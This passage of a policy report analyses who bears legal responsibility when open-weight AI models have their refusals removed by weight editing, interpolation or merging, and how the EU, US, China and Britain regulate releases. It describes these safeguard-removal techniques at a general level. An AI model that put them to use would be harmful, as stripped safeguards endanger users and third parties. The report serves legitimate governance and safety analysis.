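Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as a manufacturer of the modified product. Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law. Hacker and Holweg argue that for AI this means the AI Act, so anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act and supplies the model commercially also becomes a manufacturer. In their view, someone who edits a model's weights to remove its refusals would usually be both.

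The Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't suit an ordinary chatbot, so it would work poorly as a single test for both laws. It compares a changed system with an initial conformity assessment, which CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually lack. The other candidate is the Commission's one-third computation threshold, but a court that treated it as decisive would never find the removal of refusals substantial.

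If product safety law sets no threshold for a substantial change, the directive applies its own test, which has two conditions. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk. Neither condition depends on how much money or computation the change took, so even a free edit can be substantial. Removing the refusals from the medicine chatbot plausibly meets both conditions. An interpolation that only shortens a model's reasoning probably fails the second.

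Someone outside OpenAI who removed the refusals from gpt-oss could argue that the modification was not substantial, because OpenAI had made the same change in its own tests before release and had therefore "foreseen" it. Only editors of carefully tested models would then escape liability. A court could avoid this odd result by treating a change as "foreseen" in a risk assessment only if the manufacturer planned for it and found it acceptable. CERRE describes a related problem under the AI Act, where how broadly a provider defines its first assessment affects how much reassessment other companies must do later.

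It is also unclear when an edit is outside the manufacturer's control. Under the directive, a modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it, and open-weight licences commonly permit anyone to modify the model. If a court treated that permission as consent, the editor would not become a manufacturer by this route. The developer would also lose the defence that the defect arose after release, which would make publishing weights in Europe legally dangerous.

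The preamble helps developers somewhat, because under it a manufacturer doesn't consent to other people connecting components to its product merely by making this possible or by not forbidding it. But a licence that expressly allows modification goes further than that. Courts haven't yet had a chance to settle whether such a licence counts as consent, because the new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

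The 1985 rules continue to apply to a model that was on the European market before that date, but a substantially modified copy counts as a new product. A company that removes the refusals from an older model and starts selling the copy in 2027 could therefore come under the new directive even though the original does not.

### What the patient and the neighbour would have to prove

In Europe, the app company is the easiest party for the patient to hold liable. Its product is the whole app, so she doesn't need to show that the edit was substantial, or even that the company used an edited file. The result should be the same if the company had weakened the refusals with run-time steering. She would still have to prove that the app was less safe than the public can expect of a health app and that its advice caused her injury.

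The company might reply that the directive excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, and that medical advice is information. But the directive treats AI systems as products, and under its preamble, manufacturers are responsible when they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. The patient would argue that the fault lay in how the software behaved. This argument seems better, though a court may have to confirm it.

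An injured person doesn't need to understand the model to bring a claim. Once she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company she is suing to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as conversation logs, safety tests and records of which model it ran. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

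A company that keeps no customer data may have no logs to disclose. The patient's own screenshots would then matter more. She could also ask the court to presume a defect or a causal link because technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She would have to show that the defect or link is likely, but she wouldn't have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

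The neighbour can claim even though he never used the app. If the app was defective, the attacker's part in the damage does not reduce the company's liability to him. But he first has to prove the defect by persuading a court that the public is entitled to expect a health app not to write destructive programs. That seems reasonable for a health app, but it would be much harder to argue for a service sold to professional security testers.

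An editor who supplied the copy commercially could be liable alongside the company. The directive gives modifiers a defence if the defect relates to a part that the modification didn't affect. This defence is easy to apply to a refurbished washing machine with a new motor and an old door, but hard to apply to a neural network, because interpolation can change nearly every weight and no individual weight corresponds to medical advice.

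Hacker and Holweg offer a more practical method, which is to give the original and the edited model the same prompts. If only the edited model produces the harmful answer, they would hold the editor alone liable. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, its developer is liable, and if both contributed, the claimant can recover the full amount from either. The two would then have to divide the cost between them under national law. One way to do so would be to calculate

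edit's share = (edited model's rate − original's rate) / edited model's rate

If the original model gives the dangerous answer 2% of the time and the edited copy gives it 10% of the time, the edit accounts for 8 of those 10 percentage points, or 80%. This calculation requires the original file and proof that the edited model came from it.

In the example, the original model refused the question, so this method would clear its developer. The patient would have to argue that a model is defective if anyone can easily remove its refusals. The developer couldn't claim that the weakness was impossible to discover, because it is well known in the field. But the public can hardly be entitled to expect lasting refusals when nobody knows how to build them. The patient's argument would be stronger if the harm came from specialised knowledge that the developer could have filtered out of the training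 data, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Hacker and Holweg also want a new law to pressure developers who don't deposit their original models in the proposed repository. Courts would presume that such a developer was at fault, or that its model was defective, unless it could show that the original did not produce the harmful output. It could do this by letting a neutral expert test the original in confidence.

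The directive can make a hosting platform such as Hugging Face liable if it lets consumers buy from traders, leads an average consumer to believe that it or someone under its control supplies the product, and fails to identify a responsible party within a month of being asked. A page that clearly names another account as the uploader probably doesn't meet the second condition.

### How far member states have implemented the directive

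EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had shown no public progress.

Germany's parliament passed the necessary law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. The German rules cover apps and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

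The delay matters because a directive is addressed to governments, and a person generally can't rely on it against a private company. An Austrian patient might have to use the old law for a while, even if a German with the same injury could use the new one. National versions also differ slightly. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold for the presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult, which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules.

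### Negligence and intervening causes in American law

The United States has no comparable federal law, so the patient would mostly rely on state law. To win a negligence claim, she must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her injury. To prove causation, she must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that it was a close enough consequence of the breach that holding the defendant responsible is fair. Lawyers call this second requirement proximate cause.

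A later act by someone else, called an intervening cause, usually relieves the first party of responsibility only if it was unforeseeable or extraordinary. In the example, the stranger's edit and the company's decision to sell the result both come between the developer's release of the model and the harm to the patient. The developer can hardly call the edit unforeseeable. But the patient would also need to show that a reasonable developer would have acted differently, for example by filtering the training data or keeping the weights private.

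The neighbour's claim against the developer is weaker, because courts are more willing to treat a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of causation. They make exceptions when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. This exception is more likely to apply to a developer that released a model built for hacking than to one that released a general chatbot.

American courts also recognise strict liability for defective products, but they have traditionally asked whether the product reached the user without substantial change. The developer would rely on this test, since an edited model has plainly changed. The patient would rely on a 1995 Ohio decision, cited by Hacker and Holweg, that failing to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect, even though manufacturers aren't responsible for every misuse.

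In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, the family of a teenager who died by suicide sued the developer of a chatbot. The court ruled that the app could be a product and let a product liability claim proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Character.AI had settled and Florida had sued OpenAI. Courts had also refused to protect chatbots under Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. These cases would help the patient against the app company, but they would help less against the model's developer, because the defendants in them ran the chatbots themselves.

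### Pending American bills

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harm from AI systems, including financial and reputational harm as well as injury. According to the tracking site PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), the senators introduced the bill in September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee.

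The bill calls anyone who uses or operates an AI system a deployer, and would make a deployer who substantially modifies the system liable as its developer. The original developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused by the modification alone. But a change counts as a substantial modification only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. Developers can easily anticipate refusal removal, so the bill might not shift liability to the people who do it. The word "foreseen" in the European directive creates the same difficulty. Lawmakers could fix it by stating that deliberately removing safeguards always counts as a substantial modification.

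To prove a defective design, the patient would normally have to show that the developer could have adopted a reasonable alternative that reduced the risk. It is not clear that any such alternative would make refusals survive editing. The bill would help her more against the app company, which could be liable in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. The company could then try to recover the money. The bill would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers.

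Some states are considering similar rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act*, a February 2026 bill, would also treat a deployer as a developer after a "material and substantial change". The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 712* would let courts hold developers and deployers jointly liable. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a proposal to hold chatbot providers strictly liable.

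On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework recommending that states should not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* compares this to the statutory defences that protect gun manufacturers. If Congress adopted the recommendation, the developer would have a good defence against the neighbour's claim, because another person unlawfully destroyed the neighbour's photographs. The developer would have less protection against the patient's claim, because she did nothing unlawful and selling an edited model isn't generally a crime.

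The framework would let states keep general consumer protection laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. It refers to penalising developers, which may or may not include ordering them to compensate a victim in a private lawsuit.

In the autumn of 2026, by contrast, senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Florida's attorney general also wants companies to pay fines and compensate victims when their chatbots are involved in a crime, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

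### California's attempt to cover derivatives

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, dealt with edited copies more explicitly than most later bills. It would have required developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to take precautions over "derivatives" as well as the originals.

The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Interpolation and merging use no additional data, so the models they produce counted as copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning". Every such copy was a derivative, however little the edit cost. Models with refusals removed probably fell into the same category, since the bill listed removing safeguards among post-training modifications. The example prompts used to find the refusal direction don't train the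 model, though an editor might have argued that running them exposed it to data.

A different rule applied to fine-tuned copies. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Below that amount of computation, the text as passed counted the copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excluded nearly all ordinary fine-tuning but included free arithmetic edits, which was probably a drafting mistake.

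The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a California bill archived by AGORA, would have placed no developer duties on someone who made a cheap edit to a model. The original developer would have had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, describe how its tests dealt with later modifications, and take reasonable care that harm from a derivative could be attributed to that derivative. An early version also counted dangerous abilities that appeared only after outside experts had modified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

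This put responsibility on a company that the state could find and that could afford to run tests. But it would not have helped the patient or the neighbour, because the bill covered only mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and similarly grave harms. It also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and harms that the developer's own actions, including the release, had not caused or materially enabled. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled.

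### What licences can and cannot do

If the developer's licence forbids medical use or the removal of safeguards, the developer may be able to sue an editor or app company that ignores the ban. The ban doesn't give the patient a claim of her own, although it could help her show that the company had been warned. The ban might also help the developer argue under the European directive that it never consented to the edit. It would help the developer less under the AI LEAD Act, because a developer can anticipate a change even if its licence forbids it.

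Enforcing the licence is difficult even for the developer. The law is unsettled on whether copyright protects weights, which nobody wrote by hand. If it doesn't, the licence may bind only people who agreed to it, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed. The developer also has to find the editor and prove which model the edited copy came from.

Licence terms that require attribution, such as Meta's requirement that products acknowledge Llama, can help an injured person trace a model's origin. They work only if everyone who passes the model on keeps the original licence, and many uploaders don't.

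Licences often state that the developer supplies the model "as is" and accepts no liability. This may decide whether the developer or the app company bears the loss, but it can't defeat the patient's claim under the European directive, which forbids contracts from limiting liability to an injured person. The AI LEAD Act would similarly make unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable. A company that builds a small European software maker's software into a product can still agree not to seek repayment from that maker, but both remain liable to the victim.

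Merging models can create licence obligations that nobody can meet at the same time. Suppose one donor model's licence forbids commercial use, while another's requires every derivative to carry the same licence, which allows commercial use. No licence for the merged model satisfies both, so the editor would need permission from at least one developer before publishing it. A breach could cost the editor money or force the model offline. But it would not show whether the model was safe, so the patient would still have to prove a defect or negligence.

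### Who should bear the cost

One argument for liability is that it gives people a reason to prevent harm. A well-known American formula for negligence, from Judge Learned Hand, requires a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the app company could add a medicine filter for €40,000 a year, and this would prevent a 2% annual chance of a €3 million injury. The expected saving is €60,000, so the company should buy the filter. It knows that its customers ask about medicines, and it can test and update the whole app.

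The developer can't add such a filter, because it doesn't control software that other people run. It could withhold the weights, but then the burden B would include everything that hospitals, researchers and other lawful users would lose. That burden is probably too great if the risk is one careless health app, but it might be justified if the model could help someone cause a pandemic, because the loss L would be enormous.

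The editor can prevent the harm most cheaply of all, by not uploading the file or by warning people clearly about what has changed. But the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on someone whom nobody can find. A rough measure of the threat is

expected payment = chance of being found × (the smaller of the damages and the person's assets)

If damages are €2 million, an anonymous editor with €20,000 in assets and a 5% chance of being found faces an expected payment of €1,000, while an insured app company with a 95% chance of being found faces one of €1.9 million.

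For everyday harm, the company that serves the edited model is usually the best party to hold liable first. It can recover part of the cost from a commercial editor or the developer if they share the blame. Making developers pay for harm from every foreseeable edit would give victims a richer defendant, but it would also discourage useful releases, and developers have no practical way to prevent most of the harm. Developers should still be liable for faults already in the original model and for failing to take precautions known to work.

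This arrangement fails when no company serves the model. If the patient had downloaded the free copy and run it at home, she could seek compensation only from the editor, who is probably exempt, or the developer, whose original model had refused to answer her question. The directive allows member states to compensate such victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to set one up.

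## What governments require before weights are released

Liability rules apply only after an edited model has hurt someone, and the victim may then have nobody worth suing. Governments could instead set conditions for developers to meet before publishing weights. By December 2026 they had done little of this. The main American and Chinese rules don't require a developer to show that a model stays safe after a cheap edit. The EU's rules come closest, but only for the largest models.

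### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs several agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The developer then helps the government choose those partners, who use their early access to strengthen the defences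 of critical infrastructure.

This part of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for publishing a model. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used separate powers to require Anthropic to get export licences for two closed models.

The order doesn't mention changes that others make to a model after release, and its tests don't cover biological weapons. A threshold based on capability could still work fairly well for open-weight models if testers got past the models' refusals first, but the public can't check whether they did while the tests are secret.

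The order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The laws against such break-ins apply whether the offender used an original model or an edited one, though investigators still have to find the offender.

### The August framework and its exemption for open models

Officials showed the resulting framework to staff from leading AI companies on 4 August. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so most of what is known comes from people who attended the briefings.

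They told reporters that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. During the review, the government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Even the developer's employees would have limited access. Officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible instead of early versions.

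Supporters of the exemption can point out that open models don't yet match the top American ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) note in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The article describes an administration that wants to limit security risks without regulating so heavily that it loses the technology race to China.

A voluntary scheme also gives the American government little influence over Chinese developers, who have no need to please it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, as saying the scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He sees restrictions on Chinese models as a separate dispute about access and government purchasing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered another explanation, that the administration seems to fear a closed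 AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

Critics disagree about whom the exemption helps. It spares companies that publish weights a month of review, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, thinks this could help Chinese developers. But some companies that work with open weights fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). These companies don't know whether they could submit a model for review even if they wanted to.

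Exempting open-weight models from official review looks even odder given that people can edit them after release. The month before publication is the last chance to hold an open-weight model back, so a review is more valuable for these models than for closed ones, provided that the reviewers also test an altered copy. Extending the present scheme to open models but testing only the version prepared for launch would leave most of the problem in place.

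Administration officials told companies that they were considering extending the framework, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from Xinhua, China's state news agency, says that exempt models might face review if their capabilities improve sharply. Developers planning an open release can't easily prepare for this because they don't know what level of capability would trigger a review. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, accepts that there may be good reasons to classify the tests, but sees none for hiding how the programme works.

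Other policy documents offer little guidance. The White House's national security technology strategy, published in August, lists 15 critical areas and never mentions open weights, according to *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (Stan, 2026). A separate AI plan was still to come.

### American measures against Chinese models

The US government has considered several ways to limit the use of Chinese models. In 2025 it considered letting American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios also reported that officials had considered issuing an advisory against using the models and adding their developers to the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), no developer had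 been added to that list over the copying of American models by mid-October 2026.

Congress has focused on the AI that the government itself uses. A law already in force restricts the Pentagon's use of AI from DeepSeek and its parent, the investment firm High Flyer, as summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop all federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern" or software built on those models, with exceptions for purposes such as security research.

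The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would bar the Pentagon from using models from a list of Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Zhou reports that the ban would also cover "derivative models", whose weights or training outputs come substantially from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

This clause depends on a model's ancestry, not its behaviour. It would rule out a carefully tested American adaptation of Qwen but not an abliterated copy of gpt-oss. That may be reasonable if the worry is hidden faults or dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it does little about removed safeguards. The word "substantially" would also be hard to apply. A merge of two American fine-tuned versions of Qwen still gets nearly all its weights from Alibaba. A model trained partly on Qwen's answers contains none of those weights,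 so an inspector who compared weights would miss it.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It takes what a California State Assembly analysis calls "a very light-touch approach" and is less ambitious than SB 1047, which was vetoed. Developers must publish information about risks, but they don't have to keep a dangerous model private, and SB 53 drops the earlier bill's duties over derivatives.

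California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about a sixteenth of that. The law's duties fall on whoever trained the model, so someone who edits published weights only by arithmetic, without training, almost certainly has none.

Every developer above the threshold must publish a short report when it deploys a new model, including details such as its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments, including any role outside evaluators played. The reporting duty also applies to a "substantially modified version" of a model, but the law lets each large developer set out in its plan how it decides when a model has changed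 that much.

Removing refusals is relevant to these assessments, although the law doesn't mention it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. This includes risks from deploying a model, and "deploy" covers making the model available for others to modify. Any developer can foresee that someone will remove its model's refusals, so an honest assessment of an open-weight model should cover a copy without them. But the law doesn't require developers to test such a copy, so a company could assess only the version it releases, as long as it avoided misleading statements about the risk.

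California compares a model's help with a narrower set of alternatives than NTIA's marginal risk test did. A developer does not have to count dangerous information from its model if similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. It can therefore cite a textbook or an ordinary website, but not another foundation model such as Kimi K3. This prevents successive developers from each excusing a release by pointing to the one before.

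The law has much less effect after a model's weights are published. The required security measures protect only unreleased weights. Developers must report an unauthorised change to a model's weights that leads to injury or death, but an open licence usually authorises changes, so harm from an abliterated copy would probably need reporting only if it amounted to a catastrophe. Developers usually have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger.

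New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It focuses on companies that train frontier models, so its main duties don't apply to someone who edits one at home.

### Federal bills and the new Congress

A federal law could replace both state laws. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set national standards for risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, and developers' duties would depend on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan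 bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Independent audits would go beyond California's law, which only requires developers to report how far outsiders were involved. Auditors could test altered copies, but this isn't among the duties the sponsors emphasised.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had passed committee by 17 September, but none had reached a vote of the full House. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January will have to start again. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so Trahan's views may carry more weight in the new Congress. She wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public, whereas the June order gives the main decision to the head of the NSA. Moving the decision to a civilian agency would make the rules easier to examine, but Congress would still have to decide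 whether they cover open-weight models and edited copies.

### The EU's open-source exemption

The AI Act spares open-source developers some paperwork if they meet the European Commission's conditions. The licence must let people use, change and distribute the model, the developer can't charge for it, and the weights, architecture and instructions for use must be public.

These conditions give developers a small reason not to ban users from removing safeguards such as refusals. Such a ban restricts how users may change the model, so the licence may no longer count as free and open-source. The developer could then have to complete paperwork it would otherwise avoid. The ban would also be hard to enforce.

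The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Act's computation threshold for these is a tenth of California's, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. To reduce systemic risk under the Code, they should use safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and take account of how they release the model.

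The Code comes closer to a removal test than anything in American law, but "robust enough" leaves room for argument. The Code gives further training as its example, although a developer could hardly claim to meet the standard if simple arithmetic removed the model's safeguards. Developers can also choose another adequate way to comply. On present evidence, a developer of a highly capable open-weight model would have trouble meeting the standard with refusals alone, but would have a better case if it could show that the altered model still lacked dangerous abilities.

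### China and Britain

China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service, so publishing weights doesn't by itself bring a developer under them. A 2024 technical standard calls for a service to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. These tests measure refusals in the service as shipped, which are what abliteration changes most. DeepSeek's new release policy focuses much more on capability, but the company set that policy itself.

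In Britain, AISI advises developers to test a deliberately weakened copy before they publish weights. This advice addresses cheap edits better than the American framework does, but developers can ignore it.

### Five release policies compared

Governments have five main options for open-weight models, and could combine several of them. Each depends on an assumption about what editors can do.

| Policy | Assumption about editing | Main cost |
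|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted release | Edited copies add less harm than open access prevents | Nobody can withdraw a model that proves dangerous |
| Required removal test | Testers can find out before release what editors will manage afterwards | Expert testers and a few weeks for each model |
| Staged release | Serious faults will appear while the developer can still fix them | Delay, and computers to run the service |
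| Capability ceiling | Refusals won't last, so only ability should count | Lawful users lose the most capable models |
| Filtered training data | Editors can't cheaply restore what a model never learned | Some lost scientific ability |

A removal test decides little by itself if almost every model fails it. It becomes useful when the testers go on to measure what the altered copy can do and compare the result with a ceiling. A regulator could allow release if

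s + m ≤ c

where s is the altered copy's best score on a dangerous task, m is a margin for edits that nobody has tried yet, and c is the ceiling. Suppose c is 60 and the altered copy scores 50. With a margin of 5, the developer can publish, and with a margin of 15 it can't. The margin should be small if merging adds as little ability as Hitit and colleagues found, but they measured general skills in fairly small models. Until someone measures dangerous skills in large ones, a cautious regulator would choose a wide margin and hold back some models that were safe to publish.

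Staged release is the easiest of these policies to adopt, and Moonshot already does it. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after a closed model had reached the same score, so waiting another 30 days would have given defenders with access to closed models about 50% more time. Staged release would be harder for small developers and universities, which may not have the computers to run a public service.

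The weakness of staged release is that customers can't edit the hosted model. The developer will learn how people misuse the original and may find faults in its behaviour, but it won't see what happens when someone removes the refusals or merges the model with another. To find out, it would have to give the weights to selected testers or edit the model in-house. Staged release therefore works better alongside a removal test than as a substitute for one.

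A data-filtering rule has to take effect before training. Filtering is cheap, but a developer that learns at release that it should have filtered must train the model again. The regulator would therefore have to impose the rule before anyone knew how capable the model would be. Filtering may also do little about hacking, the only danger that officials must measure under the June order.

If one country allows unrestricted release, people everywhere can download its models, including people in countries that impose limits. A ceiling in one country can therefore leave more advanced foreign models available. In early December, an American ceiling at the level of Amazon's Ergo would have left everyone free to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was nearly three months more advanced. If an American company wanted to publish a model as good as the best closed one, stopping it might delay the release of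 such a model by about three months, until a Chinese developer caught up, assuming Kimi's lag of 93 days stayed the same.

Filtering has the same limitation, since a person who wants the missing knowledge can use a foreign model that has it. Filtering still has some value, because a hospital or school that chooses the filtered model doesn't also acquire one that can help make weapons.

A testing rule loses the least force of any rule when other countries refuse to join, because a government can test foreign models itself. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before its weights were released. They couldn't stop the release, but they could tell defenders roughly what to expect. They could also assess an altered copy and report the results as soon as the weights were public.

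Countries could agree on one danger at a time, starting with a shared limit on how much a released model can help people make biological weapons. That limit alone would leave most open-weight models unaffected, and China has its own reasons to want it. Agreement on hacking would be harder, because governments want hacking abilities for their own security agencies.
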